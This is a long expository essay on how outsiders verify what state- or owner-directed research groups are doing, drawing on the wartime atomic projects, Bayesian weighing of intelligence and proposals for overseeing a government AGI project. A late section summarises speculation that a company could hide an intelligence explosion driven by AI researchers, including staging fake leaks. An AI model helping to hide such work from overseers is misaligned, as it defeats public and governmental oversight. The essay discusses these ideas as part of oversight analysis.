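# Verifying what state-directed and owner-directed AI research groups are doing

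## What outsiders try to find out, and what evidence they have

A directed group is a research group in which a government or a single controlling owner sets the goals and the public statements. The atomic laboratories of the Second World War were directed groups, and so are some of the organisations that now build artificial intelligence (AI). Outsiders often have good reason to want to know what such a group is doing. They may be rival states afraid of a new weapon, legislators who must vote on funding, inspectors, journalists or independent researchers. In ordinary science they could read the papers and try to repeat the results, but the government or owner of a directed group can prevent this because it decides what the researchers may publish. Verification means checking claims about the group against evidence that the government or owner does not control.

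### Aims and progress

A group's aims are what it is trying to build and for what use. Its progress is how close it is to building it. Outsiders can learn one without learning the other. For example, one government may badly want a weapon but be ten years away from having it, while another has nearly everything the weapon requires but doesn't intend to make one.

Equipment may reveal little about what it is used for. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on arms control and AI, that the same fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. The same microbiologists could run it in the same building. An inspector who measures the tanks learns how much the plant could make, which bears on progress, but almost nothing about which product the director wants. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) call the ease of telling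 such uses apart "distinguishability". They argue that when it is low, states that want to limit a technology need either better intelligence or more intrusive inspection.

Aims also change faster than equipment does. In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Jack Zlotnick, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), gave the example of Soviet leaders' public assurances in the summer of 1962 that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive. He wrote that, whether or not those leaders were honest, no government's assurance binds it forever, so evidence about its current policy loses value as the weeks pass. Similarly, a research group's statement of its aims may be true in January and false by March, even if its laboratory looks the same.

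### Why the group's own word does not settle the matter

A self-report is any statement that a group or its director makes about the group. Self-reports can be incomplete because the director may hide work. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq concealed a nuclear weapons programme that went well beyond what any intelligence service had estimated, according to the *Case Study* on Iraq by the US presidential commission on American intelligence about weapons of mass destruction.

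People who direct research groups also exaggerate what those groups have achieved. The National Security Archive (2013) published a declassified FBI interview in which Saddam Hussein, Iraq's captured ruler, said he had lied about having weapons of mass destruction to keep Iran uncertain and deterred. A company's owner may have more ordinary motives for overstating its progress, such as attracting investors and recruits.

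A director can also be sincere and wrong, because subordinates who fear him tell him what he wants to hear. A former high-ranking Iraqi official recalled that at the end of 2000 Saddam told his son Qusay to deal with about seventy military vehicles that would not move. Qusay paid for repairs, and the mechanics lined the vehicles up for inspection, clean and freshly painted, but none of them would start. Qusay had already told his father that they worked, and he ordered that nobody correct the story. A foreign intelligence service with a microphone in Saddam's office would have heard him give a false account of his army that he believed was true.

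Subordinates can be unaware of what their leaders know, just as leaders can be unaware of what their subordinates know. Time's *What Saddam Was Really Thinking* reports that Iraq's generals learned only in late 2002, as American forces massed on the borders, that the country had no biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. A general who had told a foreign government a year earlier that Iraq had such weapons could have believed it.

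### The kinds of evidence

Human sources are people with access who talk, such as recruited agents, defectors, and employees who go to a newspaper, and they are the most likely way to learn a group's aims. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Mulligan, a former CIA officer, lists the intentions of foreign leaders among the things that only human sources will still be able to supply as technical collection improves. But sources invent things for money, because they have lost their access and fear dismissal, or because another service has turned them. Mulligan expects language models to make invention easier. Listeners' own opinions can also distort how they judge a source. Zlotnick describes how an analyst in 1962 might have doubted Cuban refugees who said they had seen missiles because he doubted that Moscow would be foolish enough to send any.

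Intercepts are captured signals between people or between machines. They are useful because they record what members of the group say to each other rather than what they tell the public. But a group that expects eavesdroppers can stage its conversations, and Mulligan imagines a state that generates ten fake telephone calls for every real one. A human agent who knew which calls were real, even without knowing what the callers said, could make the intercepts usable again. Intercepts and satellites are the chief "national technical means", a state's own tools for watching another state without that state's help. Journalists and most legislators have no intercepts of their own.

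Imagery covers photographs, radar and infrared pictures taken from above, and Mulligan notes that anyone can now order commercial satellite images that resolve details of about 30 centimetres. These images show construction, vehicles and cooling equipment, but very little of what happens under the roof. They can still be used to test a claim. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball said that trailers carrying biological weapons equipment drove along a particular path at one site. Imagery showed a wall across that path, but the *Case Study* records that analysts disregarded this evidence.

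Some work releases substances into its surroundings, and outsiders can collect samples of them. *What is Intelligence*, an older official American guide, gives the chemical composition of air and water as an example of this kind of evidence. Sampling suits nuclear and chemical work because particular processes leave particular substances behind. It has no close counterpart for AI work, since training a model leaves no telltale residue in the soil.

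Open sources are whatever anyone may read or buy, such as scientific papers, job advertisements, company accounts and broadcasts. Figures compiled for another purpose are especially useful for checking what a group reports about itself. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) mentions economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suspected exaggeration. Trade records, where outsiders can get them, occasionally indicate a group's aims. In 1995 United Nations inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that in 1988 Iraq had imported more bacterial growth medium than its small biotechnology industry could use for civilian purposes.

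In an inspection, outsiders visit a site with the host's consent and compare what they find with the activity the group has declared. Undeclared activity is harder to check because inspectors haven't been told where to look, so some treaties allow challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice to sites the host has not declared. The best-known standing inspection system is the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards, which are checks on civilian nuclear material. Even hosts that are complying with an agreement may resist inspection. Daley stresses that the access that reassures a visitor also exposes industrial and military secrets unrelated to the agreement.

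Devices such as cameras and power meters can keep recording inside a facility between inspectors' visits. For AI, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, include meters and network taps, which record the traffic on a data centre's cables, among six layers of checks. They concede that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. Outsiders must also be sure that the host has not tampered with the devices.

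### Weighing the evidence

Outsiders can miss a programme that exists or raise a false alarm about one that doesn't. American intelligence made both mistakes in Iraq, underestimating the nuclear programme before 1991 and claiming in 2002 that Iraq had weapons programmes it had already given up. Requiring stronger evidence before acting reduces false alarms but means missing more programmes. It therefore helps to estimate how likely it is that a programme exists and to have a rule for revising that estimate.

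Bayes' rule does this. Its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds the outsider gave the claim before seeing the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds she should give it afterward. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose analysts think there is a one in ten chance that a hidden programme exists, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then receive a satellite picture of a new guarded building with a heavy power line, and judge that such a sight is four times as likely if the programme exists as if it does not. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/(4 + 9), or about 31%. The probability has roughly tripled, but it is still more likely that the programme does not exist.

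Evidence that fits a suspicion supports it only to the extent that the evidence would be less likely if the suspicion were false. In Zlotnick's example, an analyst sees foreign troops moving to a border and judges this twice as likely before an invasion as otherwise, a ratio of 2. But late in a crisis, a state that only means to frighten its neighbour would also move its troops, so the ratio falls towards 1 and the analyst learns almost nothing from the movement.

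A director's denial often has the same defect. If he would deny a programme whether or not he had one, the ratio is 1 and his denial doesn't change the odds. An admission is usually stronger evidence, because few people confess to a programme they don't have, although Saddam's bluff is a reason not to treat one as conclusive.

Finding nothing is also evidence, and its weight depends on how good the search was. Suppose the odds that a programme exists are 4 to 9, a probability of 31%, and inspectors find nothing. These inspectors would detect a real programme 60% of the time and never report one that doesn't exist, so the chance of their finding nothing is 40% if the programme exists and 100% if it does not. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of these chances, 0.4, gives 1.6 to 9, a probability of about 15%. If the inspectors had only a 10% chance of detecting a real programme, finding nothing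 would lower the probability only to 29%.

The most common misuse of the rule is to count one source several times. Suppose a defector's report has a likelihood ratio of 4, and he then delivers a second that looks just as good. Starting again from odds of 1 to 9, multiplying by 4 twice gives 16 to 9, or 64%. But the second multiplication is legitimate only if the reports are independent, meaning that the chance of getting the second does not depend on having got the first, whether or not the programme exists. The second factor should be how much likelier the new report is if the programme exists than if it doesn't, *given that he has already made the first one*. Because a man who invented his first story will readily invent another, that factor is close to 1, and the odds remain near 4 to 9.

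If an analyst wrongly treats five such reports as independent and multiplies the odds accordingly, the result is 1,024 to 9, a probability above 99%. Curveball, whom the CIA eventually judged a fabricator, was the source of "almost 100 reports" between January 2000 and September 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. Repeated reports can mislead analysts in this way even if they never do the calculation. The commission's *Case Study* warned that daily reports on one topic give an impression of confirmation even when they all come from the same source. Separate informants can also share the same mistake. For example, two Iraqi generals recruited by different services in 2001 might have agreed about the weapons because both had believed Saddam.

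Critics of the method complained that analysts would never agree on the numbers. Zlotnick gives the Bayesians' reply, that analysts who work in words disagree just as much but hide it better. This seems right, but Bayes' rule doesn't improve a bad judgement about a single item of evidence, and users still have to find the prior odds themselves.

### What an AI project leaves for outsiders to see

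An AI model is a large mathematical function, and its weights are the numbers that determine what it does. Training is the search for good weights. A program feeds examples through the model, scores the output and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times. Running a model means putting new input through the finished weights to get an answer. Training and running a model both consist mainly of simple arithmetic, and an AI chip is a processor that does a great deal of it in parallel. A data centre is the building that holds the chips, their power supply and cooling, and the cables between them.

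Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Wasil and colleagues estimate that training the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would reach that total in about 29 days. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment drew 1.4 kilowatts, the site would draw 14 megawatts throughout, more than the combined average use of ten thousand American homes.

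The chips and electricity used for AI research leave traces. Somebody has to buy the chips from a supply chain that Daley describes as concentrated, and the purchases may show up in customs and bank records. Nearly all the electricity a site uses becomes heat, which infrared cameras can detect. Wasil and colleagues think that an outsider who could measure a site's energy supply could also estimate how much computing it does, though perhaps only well enough to catch large violations.

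Ideas and code are harder to detect than computing hardware. A better training method may take up a few pages, and a finished model's weights are a file that a thief or a colleague can copy. Neither requires visible construction, such as a new power line. This limits what outsiders can learn from chip counts, even about progress. Daley notes that more efficient methods get more ability out of the same compute, and that some models gain new abilities from extra calculation while they run, without any new training. Outsiders can learn even less about a group's aims from its chips, because one cluster, he writes, may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To learn which of these it is serving, an outsider has to see the work itself or find someone who knows what the director ordered.

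## The atomic projects of 1939–1945, as judged by enemies and by legislators

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin, led by Otto Hahn, discovered that uranium nuclei can split when neutrons strike them. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A reactor runs this reaction slowly, while a bomb runs it in about a millionth of a second. A bomb needs either nearly pure uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and has to be separated from the rest, or plutonium, which forms inside a working reactor. Both materials are very hard to make. By 1941 physicists in Germany, Britain and the United States were all working on fission in secret, and each government had to guess how far its enemies had got.

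### What the Allies believed about Germany

The first warnings came from refugees. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had helped to write. It gave two clues about German intentions. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist at a Berlin institute where uranium research was under way, was the son of a senior official in the German foreign ministry. The halt in sales was reasonable evidence that somebody in the government had noticed uranium. The family connection was weak evidence, since it would have existed whether or not the government wanted a bomb.

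The refugees' fear rested mainly on what they already knew. Germany had discovered fission, it had uranium and a strong chemical industry, and its physicists included Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics. They were right that Germany had a project. According to *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment*, it had been under way since April 1939, and until 1942 the Americans mostly thought their own programme was catching up with Germany's. The historian Mark Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of the German one.

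Heavy water gave the Allies firmer evidence of German reactor work. It contains a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons in a way that lets a reactor run on natural uranium. The only large producer was a hydroelectric plant at Vemork in Norway. Early in 1940 the German company IG Farben tried to buy the plant's whole stock, and after Germany occupied Norway the new authorities demanded more than a tonne a year. Leif Tronstad, a chemist who had helped to design the plant, passed this on to London. Laboratories ordinarily used only small quantities, so an order this large was strong evidence that Germany was trying to build a reactor, though it didn't show whether the reactor was for power, plutonium or both. Norwegian commandos wrecked the equipment in February 1943, American aircraft bombed the plant that November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining heavy water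 in February 1944.

Some human sources did report on the German physicists' aims. Thomas Powers, a journalist who wrote a book on Heisenberg, listed three such reports in an exchange with the historian Paul Lawrence Rose, printed in The New York Review of Books in October 2000. In the summer of 1939 Paul Rosbaud, a German who spied for Britain, told a scientist in London that German physicists were refusing to cooperate on a bomb. In May 1943 another German informant, Erwin Respondek, told an American consular official in Zurich that Heisenberg's institute was deliberately raising "difficulties" to slow the work. The most detailed report came in April 1941 from Fritz Reiche, a Jewish physicist who had just escaped to America. A colleague in Berlin had asked him to pass on that many physicists were working intensively on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg, and that Heisenberg was trying to delay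 it. An official who believed Reiche's whole message still had good reason to act on the news of intensive work, because even a delayed bomb might be ready before the war ended.

Even an honest expert could misread the evidence. Heisenberg visited the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941. Bohr later escaped and brought a drawing that he thought showed a German bomb to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory. The physicists there saw at once that it showed a reactor. Rose thinks it was a "reactor-bomb", a misconceived weapon that Heisenberg's assistant had worked on. The physicist Jeremy Bernstein doubts that the drawing came from Heisenberg, since others from the German project also visited Bohr.

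British intelligence gradually became less worried. Early in the war Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist working on the British bomb project, checked the lists of university lectures in a German journal and found most of the physicists teaching in their usual places, suggesting that Germany had not gathered them for a crash programme. By early 1944 the British had concluded that there was no large-scale German effort. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, continued to plan for the worst, and before the Normandy landings the Army prepared for the possibility that the Germans would spread radioactive poisons on the beaches. The two allies shared much of their evidence, but Groves wanted stronger evidence before ruling out a danger.

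### What the Alsos mission found

To settle the matter, Groves sent a mission code-named Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. Its chief scientist was Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who had not worked on the American bomb and so could not have revealed much about it if captured by the Germans. One of the mission's early alarms was false. The mission learned that a German firm had removed a large stock of thorium, a radioactive metal with possible uses in atomic work, from France. The firm had wanted the thorium for toothpaste to sell after the war.

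In late November 1944 Alsos reached Strasbourg, where Weizsäcker had held a university post. He had left, but many of his papers remained. Goudsmit and a colleague read them and found that German groups were still doing small experiments towards a reactor. Goudsmit judged that they were roughly where the Americans had been in 1940, before their large-scale effort. The papers were strong evidence because the physicists had written them for one another, not expecting an American to read them. If Germany had been building factories to make bomb material, the papers of a leading member of the project would probably have contained some trace of them. But these papers came from one man's office, and another group could have been further ahead, so the search continued.

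In April 1945 the mission found the most advanced German reactor experiment in a rock cellar at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany. The scientists had hung 664 cubes of uranium on chains in a tank of heavy water, but the chain reaction had not sustained itself. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had achieved a self-sustaining reaction in December 1942. Heisenberg wrote afterwards in *Nature* that the material "was just insufficient" and that a little more uranium would probably have been enough. Other scientists could not check this claim because, as *Nuclear archaeology* explains, much of the German data stayed classified until the 1970s, and the uranium and heavy water were taken by the Americans or Soviets or ended up on the black market.

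The Allies were right that the German project existed, and their fears about its progress were reasonable in 1940. Those fears became badly out of date in June 1942, when German physicists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. Germany then gave up trying to build a bomb during the war but continued work on the reactor. Two and a half years passed before the Strasbourg papers convinced Goudsmit that there was no German bomb.

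### Farm Hall and German progress

From July 1945 to January 1946, the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded them through hidden microphones. Soon after they arrived, one prisoner wondered whether there were any microphones, and Heisenberg laughed and said the British were too old-fashioned for that. What the prisoners said to each other is therefore better evidence than what they told their captors. In June, for example, Heisenberg had assured Major Rittner, the British officer in charge, that their experiments had got further than the captured documents showed. He and his colleagues suspected that the Allies were judging their value by those documents, and he wanted to work with British and American scientists.

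On 6 August Rittner told Hahn that the BBC had announced the bombing of Hiroshima. German History in Documents and Images' *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* records what the scientists said that evening. Heisenberg said he did not believe a word of it, and Hahn had thought such a bomb was another twenty years away. The scientists accepted the news only after the nine o'clock broadcast. Karl Wirtz, who had worked on separating uranium, remarked that Germany had had one man on the problem while the Americans might have had ten thousand. People who had nearly built a bomb themselves would have been much less likely to think the announcement was a bluff.

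When Hahn later asked Heisenberg in private how much uranium-235 a bomb required, Heisenberg admitted, "quite honestly I have never worked it out". He then tried. One neutron splits a nucleus and releases two, those release four, and after about 80 doublings there are roughly 10<sup>24</sup> neutrons, enough to split about a kilogram. A neutron travels some 6 centimetres between collisions, in a random direction each time, and a random path of 80 steps carries it on average about √80 times the length of one step. This gives

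6 cm × √80 ≈ 54 cm

for the radius of the ball. Heisenberg said that such a ball would weigh about a ton. Bernstein and Cassidy, in *Bomb Apologetics*, point out that it would weigh about 13 tons, more than any bomber of the time could lift, and that the method was wrong anyway. The ball doesn't have to contain a path of 80 steps. It only has to be large enough that, on average, more than one of the neutrons from each fission splits another nucleus before escaping, so its radius is closer to the length of a single step. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium.

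Heisenberg gave his colleagues a better calculation on 14 August. Bernstein and Cassidy see no convincing evidence that he had done it during the war. Walker is more cautious about drawing conclusions from that first evening. He thinks much of the confusion in the transcripts came from the lack of detail in the broadcasts, and from the scientists' desperate wish to believe that the Americans had not completely outdone them. Either way, the recordings, like the evidence from Strasbourg and Haigerloch, show that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

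### The dispute over German aims

The recordings were much less help in deciding whether the scientists had wanted to build a bomb. On the first evening Weizsäcker said that they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle", and that they would have succeeded if they had all wanted Germany to win. Hahn immediately said he did not believe it. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, later told a colleague that this might be true of Weizsäcker but was not true of all of them. He also recalled that at a meeting in September 1939, senior physicists had said the work must be done if there was any chance of success.

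A scientist who had held back on principle would have said what Weizsäcker said, but so might one who had tried and failed and now had to explain himself to both the victors and his own countrymen. Bernstein and Cassidy take the second view, noting that in 1940 Weizsäcker, on his own initiative, suggested making bomb material in a reactor to the German Army's weapons office. They also quote a 1959 letter in which Max von Laue, one of the prisoners, wrote that the group had developed this version of events over meals and that he had heard no ethical argument for it. But in an August 1945 letter to his son, quoted by Walker, von Laue wrote that "basically none of us" had wanted to give Hitler such a weapon.

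Powers believes that Heisenberg held back deliberately. He says Heisenberg knew early in the war that a bomb needed only kilograms of uranium-235, but later told officials that it needed tons so that they would lose interest. At Farm Hall, Hahn asked Heisenberg why he used to say 50 kilograms and now said two tons. In June 1942, when someone asked how big the core would be, Heisenberg used his hands to show the size of a pineapple. Powers also cites the messages from Rosbaud, Reiche and Respondek. These are better evidence than anything said after Hiroshima because nobody yet needed an excuse for failure. But they were second-hand, and Powers concedes that all three informants may have been misled.

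Rose replies that Heisenberg got the physics wrong. He argues that Heisenberg made the same random-path calculation in 1940, concluded that a bomb needed tons of uranium-235, and therefore saw no reason to press for one. Heisenberg also overestimated how long it would take to make enough plutonium. Rose thinks morality played no part in this, and points out that Heisenberg spoke in public and in private of the benefits of a German conquest of Europe. Powers took a figure of 10 to 100 kilograms in a 1942 German report to mean uranium-235, but Rose insisted in a later letter to The New York Review of Books that it referred only to plutonium.

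Others don't accept either account. The playwright Michael Frayn, whose play *Copenhagen* had started the exchange, believes Heisenberg never made a serious calculation. Gottstein, who defends Heisenberg, agrees and says Heisenberg was relieved not to have to choose between building the bomb and refusing an order. A former student recalled in The New York Review of Books that Heisenberg was always careless with numbers, which would explain why his estimates ranged from the size of a pineapple to tons, without any plan on his part. Walker describes how the prisoners built a legend in stages, first doubting the news, then asking whether they could have built a bomb, and finally deciding they had not wanted to. *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record* says Walker left out evidence for Rose, including his own interview with a British intelligence officer about Heisenberg's mistaken estimate.

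Most of these explanations predict the same events after June 1942. The government had decided that a bomb would take too long and never ordered Heisenberg to build one, so he never had to obey or refuse. Powers's claim is harder to reconcile with the muddled calculation at Farm Hall, because it requires that Heisenberg was still hiding his knowledge from Hahn, an idea that Bernstein and Cassidy call absurd. But Hahn's memory of 50 kilograms fits poorly with Rose's account. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, many people expected the transcripts to settle the question when the British released them in 1992. Dahn (2021), in *The Use and Abuse of Nuclear History*, observes that writers have instead used them to support "radically different arguments". In the transcripts, the men themselves argue about what they had intended, some of them for the first time.

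### What outsiders made of American silence

Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, had helped to discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. Early in 1942 he went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded to the discovery. He found neither a response nor any papers on fission by the leading American physicists, who had published on it frequently in 1939. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet atomic programme.

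Flerov's reasoning depended on how likely the absence of fission papers would have been without a secret project. Suppose a secret project would stop such papers 90% of the time. The war also moved physicists to radar work and delayed foreign journals, so suppose these disruptions alone would have left him without fission papers 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.3, or 3. But if the journals still arrive and only fission is missing from them, the ordinary explanations become much weaker. If they would produce that pattern only 5% of the time, the ratio rises to 18. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Flerov had a good argument. He knew the field and who should have been publishing in it, and he could use his own discovery to test whether they would reply.

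Flerov could not tell from the missing papers how the Americans meant to make a bomb or when they would have one. Some of those papers were ordinary science from secret laboratories. *The early development of neutron diffraction* reports that work at the American project's reactors on how neutrons scatter from crystals was also classified, and that much of the project's physics came out only at a meeting in June 1946. Moscow learned from spies what Flerov could not infer. It had a British report on the feasibility of a bomb by the autumn of 1941, before he visited the library, and in 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, handed over a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet scientists copied for their first test in 1949.

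German scientists could have noticed the same silence, but they missed the programme. Hahn said at Farm Hall that papers his American collaborators had sent him up to 1940 showed that the Americans were interested, and Weizsäcker had received a letter that year from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes at General Electric. Yet when the German foreign ministry asked Heisenberg, around the summer of 1944, whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, he answered no "with complete conviction", though he also claimed to have told an SS official in July 1944 that an American bomb was quite possible. The Germans had convinced themselves that nobody could build a bomb during the war, so even with good evidence they would have thought an American one unlikely.

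An outsider can infer much less from missing publications by AI companies today. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and the compute used to train it, citing competition as well as safety. If commercial secrecy would keep a discovery out of print anyway, silence is almost as likely without a government programme as with one, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1. A change confined to one subject would be more informative, particularly if several rival laboratories stopped publishing on it at about the same time but continued to publish on others. Even then, they might have stopped because they had all found the subject profitable.

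### What Congress knew

The American project was also hidden from the legislators who paid for it. Harry Truman, then a senator, chaired a committee that investigated waste in military contracts. In 1943 its staff began asking about an enormous plant that the Army was building near Pasco, in Washington State, to make plutonium. On 17 June Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told Truman by telephone that the plant was part of a very important secret development. Truman said this was all he needed to hear and called off the inquiry. A month later he wrote to a former senator that the plant was for a secret weapon that would make "a terrific explosion". In 1944 he asked again for someone from his committee to look into spending at the site, and Stimson refused.

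The War Department placed the project's money, about $2 billion in total, under vague headings in the military budget. Stimson and his colleagues told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the project in February 1944 and four senators in June. These seven, out of 531 members of Congress, agreed to help the money through without debate. A few members of the House visited the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in May 1945. Truman did not receive a full briefing until 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president. By then Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on the Allied bomb for more than three years.

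Truman's investigators had good evidence of a large project from its land, workers and spending, but they had no evidence of its aims or progress and depended on Stimson's word for both. Stimson was telling the truth, but he could have made the same telephone call if he had been hiding a failed project, and Truman would have had no way to tell the difference.

### Oversight of a government AI project

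In 2024 a US commission that reports to Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all kinds of mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should do this, but sets out how others could oversee it. Her main proposal is a civilian board of technical experts, with legal power from Congress to approve or forbid the training of larger models and certain uses of finished ones. Its members would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as the contractors working there. The technical teams would have to show the board that each major step was safe, and they could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

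The wartime project had nothing of this kind. Its Interim Committee, set up in 1945 to advise on atomic policy, heard from a panel of four physicists who were not full members and whose advice was not binding. Hastings-Woodhouse prefers the model of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons plants. The president nominates and the Senate confirms up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. The Department of Energy must give that board access and respond to its recommendations but may reject them, so she would give the AI board stronger powers.

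She also suggests a special inspector general, an official with technical staff and a legal right to demand records. Existing inspectors general report to Congress twice a year, with secret material removed from the public version. Employees who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command, and a representative could speak for them to keep them anonymous. The law that protects contractors who report wrongdoing covers "a substantial and specific danger", which may be hard to prove for a risk that experts dispute. She would consider extending it to anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

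Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than a hundred specialists, many of them anonymous, for *America's Superintelligence Project*. Dozens of people in government and the laboratories told them that company policy teams select what officials hear. Truman's committee had the same difficulty when all its information came through Stimson. Harris and Harris recommend that overseers talk directly and constantly to the researchers.

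These measures would give overseers their own evidence, which Truman never had. But the president would direct the project, nominate the board and control who received security clearances. The pool of candidates for the board is also small, because most experts on the risks of advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it. Outside the board and a few committees, most legislators and the public would still see only what remained after officials had removed the secrets. Private laboratories, by contrast, are now legally required to disclose some information.

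### Could an AI project stay secret?

Everyone Harris and Harris spoke to about the matter agreed that the United States could not hide a national superintelligence project's energy use from its adversaries. Spreading the work over several sites would not solve this, because the links between them would be too vulnerable, according to intelligence specialists they spoke to. Keeping the staff quiet might also be harder than in the 1940s. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak and that scientists at Los Alamos lived behind fences. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told the magazine that top engineers sent to rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, who studies the security of AI models, answered that only the small groups handling the most sensitive parts would need to live with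 extreme restrictions.

An essay called *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether a private company could keep an even more important development, an intelligence explosion, secret. This is a hypothetical period in which AI systems take over AI research and improve so quickly that they soon surpass people in every important field. The essay calls a secret one "somewhat unlikely, but plausible". A company might want secrecy to keep rivals from racing harder or to stop the government from taking control. AI workers would make secrecy easier, since the company could record everything they wrote, erase their memories and prevent them from leaving. A few human researchers might then direct thousands of them while the rest of the staff knew little.

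The essay concedes that huge data centres are hard to hide, that companies have to keep raising money, and that employees may talk, but it replies that most of the construction would happen beforehand and that, from outside, a data centre running AI researchers looks much like one serving customers. This seems right. Truman's investigators were in a similar position, able to see the plant but not what it was for. So Harris and Harris may be right that a project's existence would be obvious, but outsiders might still not know how far it had got. The essay suggests one check, which is to estimate how much compute a company needs to serve its public models and ask what the rest is used for. An outsider would need to know how many people used the models and how much compute each answer took, and the company could make the second figure very hard to guess.

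Employees are the remaining source of information, but the essay doubts that the public would believe a researcher who announced that an intelligence explosion had begun, since people have heard so many exaggerated claims about AI. One reader commented that a company could make real warnings even less credible by arranging fake leaks. Another thought that an employee would need to bring out proof, such as the models' research, logs of their work or a lot of internal correspondence. Goudsmit's best evidence in Strasbourg was also correspondence, and he could read it because an army had captured the city.

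## Soviet captive scientists and the date of the first Soviet bomb, 1945–1958

When the war ended, the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union was trying to build one. American and British intelligence knew about the Soviet project from the beginning and soon knew the names of many people working on it, but in 1949 they still misjudged its progress by several years. Stalin's secret police ran much of the work, and some of the scientists were their prisoners.

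### Research by prisoners

A sharashka was a secret Soviet laboratory whose scientists and engineers were prisoners. In May 1930 the authorities ordered engineers convicted of "wrecking", or sabotage, to repair the damage they had supposedly done. The secret police were to house the work on their own premises and supply books, materials and equipment. The charges were often a pretext. Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* reports that the Bolsheviks distrusted specialists trained before the revolution but needed their experience, so they accused them of sabotage and set them to work on weapons and industrial problems.

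Later the police also picked specialists out of the labour camps. A prisoner who went to a sharashka escaped hard labour, usually lived much better than in a camp, and might hope for early release, but he knew that the police could send him back. Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, designed the Tu-2 bomber with his team while they were prisoners. Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, was also an inmate.

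Laboratory B, which opened in 1946 beside Lake Sungul in the Urals, was a sharashka for atomic work. Its staff studied how radiation affects plants and animals, and how to separate and store radioactive waste from reactors. Nikolai Timofeev-Resovsky, a geneticist who had run a department in Berlin for many years, headed its biology division. The secret police had arrested him in September 1945 on a false denunciation, and he received a ten-year sentence. Malnutrition in the camp at Karaganda damaged his eyesight. General Avraami Zavenyagin, who was in charge of the captured scientists, wanted his skills for the atomic project and moved him to Laboratory B in 1947. His wife and son joined him the next year in a house as good as those planned for the German staff.

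At most 26 Germans worked there, alongside Soviet scientists who were mostly political prisoners or exiles. *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018) summarises what the Germans later told Western interrogators. Guards delivered highly radioactive waste from a nearby plutonium plant in one-litre steel canisters, some of which leaked, and the Germans saw no sign of protective measures. The Germans separated strontium, caesium and other elements from this waste for experiments.

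### The Germans who went east

The Soviet Union took about 3,000 German specialists to its laboratories and factories between 1945 and 1947, according to Mick's *Serving Two Dictators*. Some of the atomic scientists went in 1945. Most of the other specialists, including experts in rockets, aircraft and optics, went on the night of 21–22 October 1946, when the Soviet authorities put about 2,300 specialists and their families on trains without warning.

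Some of the scientists had agreed to go to the Soviet Union. The physicist Heinz Barwich, who was thirty-three and unemployed, with three small children and a fourth on the way, said the decision was not difficult. Others later gave loftier reasons. Manfred von Ardenne, who ran one of the atomic groups, claimed he had helped because a Soviet bomb would create a balance of power and preserve peace. Mick doubts this, since von Ardenne had first offered his services to the Americans and had little choice once the Red Army reached Berlin before they did.

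The Germans had better conditions than most Soviet prisoners, and some won large prizes, but guards watched them constantly and they could not go home. They had little say in what they worked on. While some of the rocket engineers were still in Germany, Soviet officials told them they would be developing rockets to carry post.

### What compulsion does to information

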